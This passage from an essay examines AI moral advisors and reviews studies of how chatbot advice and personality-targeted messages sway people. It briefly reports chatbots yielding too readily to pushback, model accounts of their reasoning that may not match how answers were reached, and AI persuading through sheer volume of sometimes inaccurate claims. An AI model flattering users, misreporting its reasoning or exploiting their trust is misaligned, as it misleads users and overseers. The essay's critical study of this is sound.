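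Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user question each other. If a user has given up a demanding moral theory, the advisor might ask what she felt when it recommended giving her money away, whether her beliefs had ever seemed too demanding before, and what makes this time different. It asks for more explanation when a change is large, sudden and poorly motivated than when it is small. She only has to show that her values have changed, not that the new ones are right, and she can demand reasons from the advisor too. If the evidence is inconclusive, the advisor leaves its models as they are and waits.

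The advisor also tells the daughter when her actions conflict with her stated values, while leaving her free to go ahead. It might say, "You told me he should decide for himself, but you've booked a place for him without telling him."

This is a better answer than either simple policy, and it partly meets Liu and colleagues' doubt about whether people have stable values for a machine to record. Lang's advisor doesn't need to identify the user's "true" values at one moment, because it keeps asking. But it needs a theory of how values change, and Lang accepts that its designers can't be neutral about that. His test for weakness of will is also shaky. He suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself is evidence of a lapse, while feeling estranged from the old ideal suggests a real change. The daughter is prone to guilt and might feel she had betrayed herself whatever she decided, so an advisor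 that didn't know this about her would misread her.

### Arguing from premises one doesn't share

An advisor that works from its users' values will have to argue from Catholic premises in one conversation and utilitarian ones in the next. It can't believe all of these premises, so the practice may look insincere. Political philosophers have debated a similar practice among citizens.

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) describes reasoning from conjecture, in which one citizen argues from what she believes to be another's religious or moral doctrine. She tries to show him that, whatever he may think, he can still endorse a reasonable conception of political justice. If he fears that his religion forbids tolerating other faiths, she might suggest that God himself sets limits to our liberty, offering this as something he could say consistently with the rest of his faith. Rawls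 insists that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative", so she must be open about her intentions and about the fact that she isn't asserting the premises herself.

Wong (2019), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, cites the example of a 2015 speech by Bernie Sanders, then running for president, to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders, a secular Jew, quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable, and said he was no theologian. He changed few of the students' minds, though some praised his sincerity.

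*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman, 2012) defends the practice against three charges: that it is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that an outsider has no authority to interpret someone else's doctrine.

Schwartzman answers the charge of insincerity by arguing that a speaker who discloses enough can conjecture honestly and respectfully. Wong turns this into two conditions. The speaker must reveal what she really believes and why she is arguing this way, and she must be willing to change her own mind, even about her liberal principles. Schwartzman answers the charge about authority by saying that an outsider can set out her scholarly credentials. When some believers say that only the devout can understand their faith, she can reply that a doctrine outsiders cannot learn is a poor basis for political power.

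Schwartzman also rejects the charge of cultural imperialism, as do Clayton and Stevens (2019) in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, though they are otherwise sceptical about conjecture. They point out that someone who conjectures accepts the other person's starting points for the sake of argument, and so doesn't impose alien ones. Their own worry is the practical one that listeners may find even a sincere outsider biased, arrogant or ignorant, and that frankness can make this worse. Saying "I think your belief is false, but if I held it I would draw this conclusion" is honest but doesn't sound very respectful. Clayton and Stevens would generally leave conjecture to fellow believers.

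### When the speaker is a machine

Some of this carries over to AI easily. An advisor could tell the daughter: "You've said that the commandment to honour your father binds you. I'm not claiming that it does, but on one reading it supports respecting his refusal. Others in your church would say it means taking him into your own home." The last sentence matters because an advisor that reaches a verdict first and then searches her faith for support can usually find some. An advisor also needs a much better argument to tell her what her faith *requires* than to argue, as in Rawls's conjecture, only that a believer *can* accept a conclusion.

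Wong's demand that speakers reveal their own beliefs is harder to apply to an AI system, since philosophers dispute whether such systems have any. But a system can report the verdict it gives when it has no user's values to consider. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 suggested much smaller gifts in conversation than when the researchers asked it directly. An advisor that followed Wong's rule would mention such a difference.

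An account of one's reasons is useful only if it is true. Sanders presumably knew why he was quoting Amos, but a language model's after-the-fact account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, a problem that Lang acknowledges. Wong's other condition is willingness to change one's mind. Chatbots tend to give way too readily when users push back, which is the opposite of the worry he had about politicians.

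The problem of authority is also different here. Clayton and Stevens expect believers to dismiss an outsider, but people often trust machines more than they should. Admitting "I don't share your faith and I may have misread it" might have lost Sanders some of his audience, but the same admission from an AI would help the daughter by giving her a reason to check with someone who does share it. Schwartzman's complaint about doctrines that outsiders cannot learn has less force here because it concerns the use of political power, and the daughter isn't making law. She may reasonably prefer advice from inside her church, which a chatbot like Father Justin could only imitate.

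Sanders also spoke in public, so everyone in the hall heard the same verses. To be as open, an AI advisor would also have to tell each user that it argues for the same conclusion differently with other people.

With these additions, openness can justify arguing from a user's values, but it does much less to justify psychological pressure. If the advisor says "I'm relying on your belief that you should honour your father", the argument is as good as it was before. But admitting that it is relying on the user's tendency to feel guilty adds no reason to keep the father at home.

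### When the user's values are bad

The standard objection to starting from people's own values is that some people have terrible ones. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, raises it against software that Savulescu and Maslen had proposed. The software would ask users to give each value on a list a weight from 0 to 1. Someone who cared greatly about not harming others, a little about the law and not at all about the environment might enter 1, 0.5 and 0. The software would then score each possible action by how far it upheld or compromised these values.

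Klincewicz imagines a racist named John who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. John sincerely gives justice and benevolence the maximum weight, so the software advises him to report the officer. He ignores the advice because he doesn't think Chinese people fully count. If the software responded by adjusting his weights, he would protest that he already cares about justice as much as anyone.

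Lang considers a similar case, an aspiring eugenicist who wants to eradicate disability by force. He says one could accept that the advisor will have some users like this, since many technologies serve bad ends as well as good ones, or build it to reject values far outside present moral debate. He trusts co-reasoning more, because it makes the eugenicist examine views that might otherwise never be questioned. If self-examination tends to weaken bad values, personalised advice should make such people morally better.

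That "if" is an empirical claim, and Lang offers no evidence for it. John's case suggests that it is sometimes true. He says he values fairness, so an advisor can ask what makes the officer's conduct fair and what about the victim changes the answer. The advisor has then found a gap between John's stated values and his conduct without adding any premises of its own. But a bigot who had thought his position through and gave fairness no weight would have no such gap, and an advisor working only from his values could only help him apply them.

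It would help if the advisor made clear that it wasn't endorsing those values. Lang's advisor would never tell users what is right, only what they would tell themselves if they were more like the people they want to be. That is honest, but many users will hear "by your own standards, you should do this" as "you should do this". The advisor still needs limits that no user can change, like those that Giubilini and Savulescu left to a panel of experts.

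### Rhetoric in a good cause

Klincewicz wants a machine that goes further and tells John he is wrong. It would build arguments from Kant's ethics, utilitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice, perhaps choosing whichever is closest to John's own outlook. Any of them would make him face a conflict between his racism and a serious moral theory. Klincewicz admits that John would probably remain racist even then. But he sees some hope because people can trust machines where they distrust one another, sometimes more than is warranted. A well-designed moral reasoner could exploit that trust, and John might accept an argument from a computer that he would reject from a neighbour.

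He defends this with Aristotle's view that rhetoric is a proper way to reach people whom scientific argument doesn't persuade. He answers the charge of manipulation by saying that the machine gives John reasons and invites him to think. He adds that the machine can't look down on John because it has no attitudes, and that John agreed to its influence when he chose to consult it.

The two halves of this proposal don't fit together well. John has improved if he reports the officer because he understands the argument, but if he does it because computers seem trustworthy, he has deferred to the machine and the argument played no real part. He would also do what a computer told him when its argument was bad. The machine's lack of attitudes doesn't help much, because its designers have attitudes and have decided in this case to take advantage of a weakness.

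The proposal, though bold, does not support targeting John's psychology. Undue trust in machines is common enough that exploiting it requires no profile of the user. Klincewicz also borrows Tsai's list of ways to manipulate someone while giving her reasons, which includes playing on her neuroses. He defends his machine by insisting that it does nothing of the kind.

### Giving everyone the same advice

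*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that an advisor without a profile of its user still favors some people over others, though critics of tailoring often write as if it were neutral. Developers usually train chatbots on pooled human ratings, which fit the model to an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like careful ones, the model learns to be blunt. With each further question on which people differ, the model fully suits fewer of them. If people split 60 to 40 on five unrelated questions, a model that sided with the majority each time would suit only about 8% of them on all five (0.6⁵).

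The average also leans towards certain groups, since the raters are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. Models asked to describe a wedding tend to describe a Western one, and the care-home advice may have the same slant. "He understands the danger and has said no" largely settles the question if the decision is the father's alone, but it would be only one consideration in a family where the children decide such things together.

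Gârbacea concludes that making everyone use a system built for the majority is "also a form of manipulation, operating through homogenization". As evidence that uniform models affect what people express, Gârbacea cites an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues. Extensive use of a language model in that experiment produced nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. The experiment was about writing, so it applies to moral advice only by analogy. "Manipulation" is too strong a word, at least in Susser and colleagues' sense, since a model can press majority values on people without exploiting any weakness. But imposing values on people without telling them is still bad, and supporters of a ban on tailoring can't treat the untailored answer as a neutral starting point.

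An advisor could also address this problem without tailoring, by giving every user two or three serious views of the care-home question, including one that few of its raters hold. That would take longer to read, and the daughter would have to work out for herself where she stands, but nobody would need to collect a profile of her.

Gârbacea doesn't defend unlimited personalisation either. A model that understood a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could exploit them, Gârbacea warns, and one that served a user's present values too well might stop the user from revising them. The proposal is therefore to let systems adapt style and level of detail freely, add safeguards on value-laden subjects and with vulnerable people, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone.

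Moral advice is hard to place in this scheme because it is value-laden by definition, but most of it also concerns someone outside the conversation who could be harmed. The daughter's values can reasonably shape the advisor's starting premises. They shouldn't determine how much her father's interests count, just as John's values shouldn't determine whether the officer's victim counts.

### From values to psychology

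So far the case for tailoring has concerned reasons. An argument can state the daughter's promise and her faith as premises, which she can see and dispute, but her proneness to guilt is not a premise of this kind.

Psychological targeting is easiest to defend when it helps people overcome weakness of will. Lang suggests that an advisor could help people act on their commitments by making them feel "more salient, pressing, and worthwhile". Different things move different people, so to do this well an advisor would need to know what moves the daughter. Suppose she has decided to respect her father's refusal, but every Sunday night she nearly rings the care home. She might welcome a message written to strengthen her resolve. Lang would let users choose how forcefully their advisor tries to influence them, with a cautious setting for anyone who has no firm view. He admits that people can hardly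 predict how a system tailored to them individually will affect them, so their consent may not be well informed.

This supports using her psychology, with her permission, to help her carry out a decision, but not to help her reach one. The Anchoring Problem makes the two hard to separate. Her urge to ring the home may be a lapse or the first sign that she has changed her mind. An advisor that uses guilt to hold her to the plan has already treated the urge as a lapse. If the guilt works, her doubt goes away without anyone finding out which it was.

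Psychological knowledge can also protect a user's judgement. Savulescu and Maslen's software would warn users that lack of sleep makes people more inclined to favour the greatest total benefit, so that a tired user could check her view against her lasting principles. Klincewicz objects that those principles may be the mistaken ones. Even then, the software would openly inform her of an influence on her thinking and leave her to correct for it. An advisor could likewise remind the daughter that she tends to feel guilty whichever way she decides, so her guilt is a poor guide here.

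Tone is a harder case because every message has one. Lang makes a similar point about influence in general, that there is rarely an unbiased way to convey anything. A frightened person may be unable to follow an argument delivered coldly, and an advisor that ignored her fear would serve her badly. Speaking gently so that she can think seems more like fitting the explanation to her than like pressuring her. But a gentle tone can also lower her guard. It is easiest to defend when it helps her see the advice's flaws as readily as its strengths.

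## The case that tailoring is not the main danger

Suppose a regulator forbids AI advisors to use anything they know about a user's psychology. The daughter asks about her father, the advisor plainly tells her to leave him at home, and she does. Someone who doubts that tailoring is the main danger would say that most of the influence of AI moral advice already works this way. If people follow advisors that know nothing about them, restricting the use of psychological profiles would not solve the larger problem. Experiments on moral advice give this view considerable support, though some show less than they first seem to.

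### Advice with and without an argument

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before answering, participants read advice either for or against pushing him. Some saw a recommendation with an argument, and others saw the recommendation alone. ChatGPT had written all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a moral advisor. This is the share of each group who then judged it right to push:

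| Supposed source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Participants' answers depended heavily on which recommendation they received. Adding an argument made the advice seem more plausible to them, but it had no detectable effect on whether they followed the advice, regardless of who they thought had written the argument.

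Krügel and colleagues suspect that people take advice to escape a hard choice and find a justification afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave their advisor less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral advisor. But they rated the same advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included an argument). They seem to have made up for the advisor's lack of authority by finding its advice more plausible.

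As noted earlier, being convinced is good evidence only for people who accept sound advice more readily than unsound advice. In these results, 77% of the people who read ChatGPT's bare recommendation to push agreed with it, and 77% of those who read its bare recommendation not to push agreed with that. If one of these answers is right, participants accepted the right and the wrong advice equally often, so their agreement was no evidence of which was right. Where people respond to advice this way, their agreement is already almost no evidence that the advice is sound, so psychological tailoring can't weaken that evidence much further.

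The bridge case probably exaggerates the problem. Krügel and colleagues chose it because advice had surprisingly strong influence on it in their earlier work, and they analysed only participants who could afterwards identify both the advice and its source. Nobody answered without advice, so we can't tell from the figures how many people changed their minds. The daughter also knows her father and has probably worried about him for months, whereas few participants are likely to have had a settled view about pushing strangers off bridges.

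She might still be wrong about how much an advisor had influenced her. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, a summary of the researchers' earlier experiment, reports that 80% of participants denied that the advice had affected their answers. Yet when they said what they would have answered without it, they still leaned towards the side the advice had taken. Asking users whether an advisor has swayed them is therefore a poor test of its influence.

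### Good enough to follow

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds that he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

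In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice that supposedly came either from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but both sources influenced them equally. In the second study, 490 people first put their own questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Participants rated its advice very poorly. But when it then produced a sensible-looking paragraph about the laptop or a similar case, they were influenced about as much as by the same paragraph from the helpful version.

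In the third study, with 663 people, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option but gave good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Advice without reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards selfishness, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

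That conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't show that good reasons are useless. The group given good reasons and the group given none moved by 8.4 points on average, which implies about 10 points for the group given good reasons, 3 more than for the other. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the margin of error on that gap at about 4 points either way, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect. The version without reasons also restated the dilemma, including the fact that the laptop would fetch $300 online, which is the main reason for the selfish choice, so participants had little left to learn from an argument. The daughter might have more to learn, for instance about what paid help could do for her father.

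Wolff reached similar conclusions in a doctoral dissertation. Across four studies, AI and human advisors were about equally persuasive, and Wolff describes AI advice as a way to save effort on moral decisions. Participants were more likely to revise a decision if they found the advice helpful, which suggests they used some judgement. But if Krügel and colleagues are right about justification after the fact, some participants may have called the advice helpful because they had already followed it.

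### Conversations that pull both ways

A single paragraph of advice is a weak test of what a chatbot can do in conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng and colleagues had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After four of the ratings, participants discussed the case for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their rating. After the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

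The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below it. Among the 47 people who took part in the follow-up, the ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given any ratings below 5, and the average of these rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67 over the same period. The average rating for cases followed by neutral chat barely changed.

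Choosing the direction from the first rating means the results can be confounded by regression to the mean. A rating of 8 reflects partly a settled view and partly chance, such as a hasty reading or a bad mood. When people rate the same case again, the chance part is usually different, so very high ratings tend to fall and very low ones to rise even if nobody has argued with them. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction regression would have moved them anyway. The control group's steady average doesn't rule this out, because falls among high ratings and rises among low ones cancel out.

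The researchers therefore divided the control cases into those that had started above 5 and those that had started below. Neither group changed detectably over the five minutes of chat, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did, so regression is unlikely to explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, though, the control ratings that had started above 5 fell, as regression predicts, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered held steady. The researchers treat this steadiness as a sign of lasting persuasion, but the fall in the control ratings also reduced the difference in total change between the two sets. The size of the lasting effect remains uncertain because the paper doesn't compare the total change, from first rating to last, with the change in control cases that started at a similar level.

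Discussing any moral case for five minutes may also make people's ratings less extreme, whichever side the chatbot takes. The study could have tested for this by using a neutral discussion of the same cases as the comparison, instead of a chat about cats and dogs.

The experiment is also imperfect evidence about tailoring, because the chatbot's arguments were not generic. The chatbot had no personality profile, but it knew each person's rating, asked for the reasons behind it and restated them before offering a consideration on the other side. The sceptic can cite the study to show that a chatbot needs very little information about people to influence them, but not that it needs none.

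Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave their chatbots fixed outlooks instead. One argued from moral rules and the other from the best overall consequences. They randomly assigned each of 124 people to one of the two chatbots. Participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same 20 with their chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The two groups moved in different directions, which regression to the mean can't explain because assignment was random.

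In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a larger benefit, and in the other half the benefit is too small to justify the harm. Someone who refuses to cause harm in both leans towards rules, while someone who refuses only when the benefit is small leans towards consequences. Each leaning has its own score. Among people who talked to the rule-based chatbot, the average score for rules rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was still 0.37 after two weeks. Among the others, the average score for consequences rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and was 0.44 after two weeks. About three quarters of each change therefore remained.

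People may have remembered what the chatbot said, because they were judging the dilemmas they had discussed with it. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested for wider effects. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's preference for rules, which was associated with less support for new policies on subjects as different as vaccination and abortion. The consequence-based chatbot had no comparable effect on policy views. The link to policy views comes from a statistical model of how one attitude leads to another, so it is weaker evidence than the change in the dilemma scores.

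Of the moral experiments, this one best supports the sceptic. The researchers describe no user profile, and each chatbot promoted the same outlook to everyone. The experiment also fits Benn and Lazar's worry about the power of companies that can send everyone the same message.

### More claims in less time

Chatbots can also outdo people who are trained to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, ordinary people moved ratings by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. In the experiments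 with these groups, AI models moved ratings by about 13.9 points.

The models had instructions to persuade by supplying information, and their advantage seems to have come from how quickly they could supply it. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers then coached the debaters on the AI that had beaten them, and limited one version of the AI to human speed and length. The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims correlated closely with the amount of persuasion. The number of *accurate* claims correlated less closely, and participants were largely unable to tell when a partner gave them false information.

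Reasons hardly mattered in the moral experiments, but the tasks there were different. Views about policy depend partly on facts that people don't know, and a chatbot can supply dozens of them in 15 minutes. In the laptop case, everyone already had the relevant facts. In both kinds of study, people were poor at telling good support from bad, unless it was as bad as the claim that laptops are sentient.

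Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade better. One is that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, an advisor can send many arguments instead of tailoring one. The advisor that drafted twelve bad arguments needed its knowledge of the daughter to pick one that would work. An advisor without a profile of her could send all twelve and have the same 72% chance of convincing her. However, she would also see the arguments that failed, which a tailored message would leave out, and those might make her suspicious.

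Some evidence suggests that attention to the individual adds little. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But persuaders chose their own approach, and this category combines appeals to the partner's values with methods unrelated to those values.

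An advisor's instructions may matter more than its knowledge of the user. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to raise money for Save the Children from people who could give away any part of a £1 bonus. It raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. In the lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues, AI advised participants on how much to give and made no detectable difference to donations. An earlier study of political persuasion, with about 77,000 participants, attributed more of AI's persuasive power to training and prompting than to personalisation.

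### Outside the laboratory

Chatbots have changed people's opinions substantially in experiments, but have yet to produce obvious effects outside them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If fifteen minutes of conversation could substantially change someone's convictions, one might expect large changes in opinion that researchers could trace to AI, and these have not appeared. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports little evidence so far that anyone is using these systems for malicious persuasion at scale.

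Hackenburg and colleagues suggest why the results might not hold outside an experiment. Their participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. Few people would give a political campaign that much attention. The effects also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, the researchers did not detect any effect on a new donation.

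These are good reasons to doubt predictions of mass persuasion, but they are less reassuring about moral advice. Someone who asks an advisor for help is already paying attention and may need to be persuaded only once. If the daughter signs a contract with a care home within days of hearing the argument, it will help her little if the argument loses its force months later.

The lack of visible change in public opinion is also weaker evidence than it seems. Unlike a campaign, which pushes everyone in the same direction, an advisor may encourage one family to keep a parent at home and another to choose residential care. National averages could then stay level while many individual decisions changed, just as the control ratings in Hong Kong looked steady while high ones fell.

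The gap between the laboratory and ordinary life doesn't help the sceptic rank the dangers. If persuasion is weaker outside experiments, tailored and untailored persuasion may both be weaker, and tailoring could still account for the same share of the remaining effect.

### How tailoring could add to deference

None of the experiments on moral advice compared tailored arguments with generic ones. They show that AI can influence people without profiling them, but not whether profiling would increase that influence, or by how much.

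If people follow any recommendation that isn't plainly absurd, tailoring the reasons might make little difference. But Landes and colleagues' account also suggests that tailoring could make people more likely to defer. People defer unless something in the advice puts them off, and different people are put off by different things. An appeal to scripture might make an atheist stop and think about advice that she would otherwise have followed. An advisor that tailored its argument to her could leave the scripture out, and she would defer as readily as everyone else. Tailoring would then work by removing what prompts people to judge for themselves. No experiment described here tests this.

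In the bridge experiment, 23% of those who read ChatGPT's bare recommendation to push the stranger rejected it. If tailored arguments had persuaded a fifth of that group (an invented figure), agreement would have risen by less than 5 points, which is small beside the effect of the recommendation itself. But all of the added agreement would have come from people who had resisted the advice, some of them presumably because they had thought about it.

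The sceptic is right that a ban on tailoring would leave deference in place. The daughter defers equally to the two advisors compared at the start, one with her profile and one without. But the ban could still be worthwhile, because whatever is wrong with using her guilt remains wrong even if deference is the bigger problem. The two problems also need different remedies. To reduce deference, an advisor could ask what she thinks before giving a verdict, or decline to give one. Either way, it could still choose its questions to suit her anxieties.

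The experiments are also a problem for defenders of tailoring, who hope that an argument from the user's own values will help her think the matter through. If she mostly takes the recommendation and ignores the reasons, an argument from her faith will give her no more understanding than a generic one, though it may make her more comfortable about deferring. People might pay more attention to reasons that start from what they care about. Landes and colleagues gave everyone in each group the same reasons, so their results don't rule this out.

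The sceptic's argument is strongest on priorities. A regulator with time for only one rule would do better to address the bare recommendation, which on present evidence affects most users. A rule about profiles could even make matters worse if companies advertised their compliance, because users might take "we don't personalise" to mean that the advisor isn't influencing them, and check its advice less carefully.

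## Do messages matched to personality persuade better?

Some studies of advertisements, political messages and charity appeals have compared tailored messages with generic ones, which the experiments on moral advice did not do. The messages in these studies are short and the reader can't reply, so the writer has to decide in advance what to say to whom. The results give a first idea of how much a profile of the reader helps a writer persuade.

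### Five traits and a list of Likes

Most of this work uses the Big Five, a model that scores people on five personality traits. Openness is a preference for novelty. Conscientious people are organised and careful, extraverts seek company and excitement, and agreeable people value harmony with others. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant feelings, and the daughter in the care-home case would probably score high on it. Psychologists measure the traits by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves.

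Online behaviour can stand in for a personality questionnaire, which an advertiser can't give to millions of people. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, used a database of millions of users' Facebook Likes and their scores on a 100-item personality test. They averaged the scores of everyone who had liked a page to find what sort of person it attracted. People who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

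*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (2023) links personality to the text people prefer to read, and cites a finding that an algorithm given 300 of someone's Likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. Such studies usually measure accuracy against the person's own questionnaire answers, so the algorithm also learns any flattering mistakes people make about themselves.

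### The Facebook experiments

Matz and colleagues ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook. The first, for a British beauty retailer, reached 3.1 million women in a week. Some advertisements were designed for extraverts and others for introverts, and the researchers targeted both groups with both kinds. They classified each woman as an extravert or introvert from a single Facebook Like. The figures below are purchases per 100,000 women reached, calculated from the published counts.

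| Audience | Advertisement for introverts | Advertisement for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Overall, matched advertisements led to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women and mismatched ones to 9.8. The abstract's figure of up to 50% more purchases is correct, but the absolute difference is only about five purchases per 100,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks (0.33% either way), so the whole gain came from more women buying after they clicked.

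The second campaign promoted a crossword app to 84,176 people and matched its wording to openness. About 0.66% of people who saw a matched advertisement installed the app, compared with 0.51% of the others. The click rate was also higher for matched advertisements, at 1.5% versus 1.1%. Nearly all the extra installations came from people low in openness.

The first two campaigns compared matched messages with mismatched ones. The third, for a bubble-shooting game, compared a matched message with the company's standard advertisement. The game's usual audience was introverted, so the researchers replaced "Ready? FIRE!" with "Phew! Hard day?" and an invitation to wind down with a puzzle. Clicks rose from 0.56% to 0.73% and installations from 0.32% to 0.37%. But the new wording may simply have been better copy that would have appealed to extraverts too. Matz and colleagues report further analyses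 suggesting that this can't fully explain the increases.

In a 2018 letter, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection that Facebook's delivery system had undone the random assignment. When a user has a free advertising slot, the system chooses an advertisement partly by predicting how that user will respond. Suppose it showed the quiet beauty advertisement to introverts who often bought cosmetics and the lively one to introverts who seldom did. The quiet one would then sell more even if the two were equally persuasive. Matz and colleagues showed both advertisements to both audiences, which accounts for one advertisement being better in general or one audience being keener to buy, but not for differences in which members of an audience saw which advertisement. Matz and colleagues replied that the delivery system was very unlikely to explain their results.

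Later evidence shows that the problem is common, at least on the platform as it now works. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared one campaign with another. They checked dozens of user characteristics in each test, and in 22% of these checks the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Only 0.16% of checks showed such a difference in tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, where the delivery system treats both groups alike. Most of the researchers work for Meta, Facebook's owner, though they also include Gordon. They note that advertisers often want to know the combined effect of the message and its delivery. The 2017 campaigns were informative about that combined effect, but they are weaker evidence that the wording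 itself changed anyone's mind.

### Language models as copywriters

People had to write the 2017 advertisements by hand, which limited how many versions a campaign could use. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments with 1,788 people to test whether ChatGPT could do the writing. In a typical prompt, they requested an iPhone advertisement "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The experiments took place online and measured opinions and intentions, so no delivery system could affect the results.

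Of the 33 matching effects the researchers tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Openness and extraversion gave the most consistent results, while agreeableness gave no consistent results. In the first experiment, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.4 standard deviations further towards the extravert's advertisement.

However, the researchers compared that advertisement with one written for introverts. Only the final experiment, with 297 people, included generic advertisements. The researchers already knew these participants' personalities from earlier studies, and had ChatGPT write two advertisements to suit each person's most pronounced trait, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike trainers. Participants rated the tailored Rome advertisement 0.24 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.16),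 and said they would pay $58 more for the trip (*d* = 0.19). For the trainers, the differences were about half as large in standardized terms and too small to distinguish from chance.

Length may account for some of the Rome result. In the paper's examples, the generic advertisement has about 70 words, while the tailored ones have more than 90 and include more suggestions for things to do.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used a language model to score how much each of ten real British political advertisements would appeal to people high in openness. They then asked 440 people, and later 804 more, to rate how persuasive the advertisements were from 1 to 5. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for each standard deviation of distance between a reader's openness and the advertisement's score. In two more studies of about 800 people each,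 AI models rewrote the advertisements for readers high or low in openness. The effect was 0.03 with ChatGPT and a non-significant 0.01 with the older GPT-3.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter in close elections. They estimate from a simulation that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people per 100,000. But the simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, and someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their vote. It also compares a perfect match with a typical degree of mismatch. The abstract contrasts personalised advertisements with "nonpersonalized" ones, but no group in these studies saw an advertisement written for everyone.

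Hackenburg and Margetts did include such a group in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 demographic and political information from 8,587 people and had it write messages on four political issues. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, tailoring could still have helped by a little under one point, but not by much more. Varying the number and type of personal details made no clear difference either.

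### Matching the wrong thing

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had both worked on the ChatGPT experiments, replied that Hackenburg and Margetts had tailored their messages to the wrong characteristics. As Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) summarise the argument in *Personalized to Persuade*, there is no reason to expect a benefit from matching a message to someone's demographics if those demographics don't matter to her. Personality traits and moral values should work better. The daughter may be 55 and live in a small town without seeing either fact as part of who she is, so opening an argument with "As a woman in your fifties" would only show her that the advisor knows her age. An argument about keeping promises might appeal to something she cares about.

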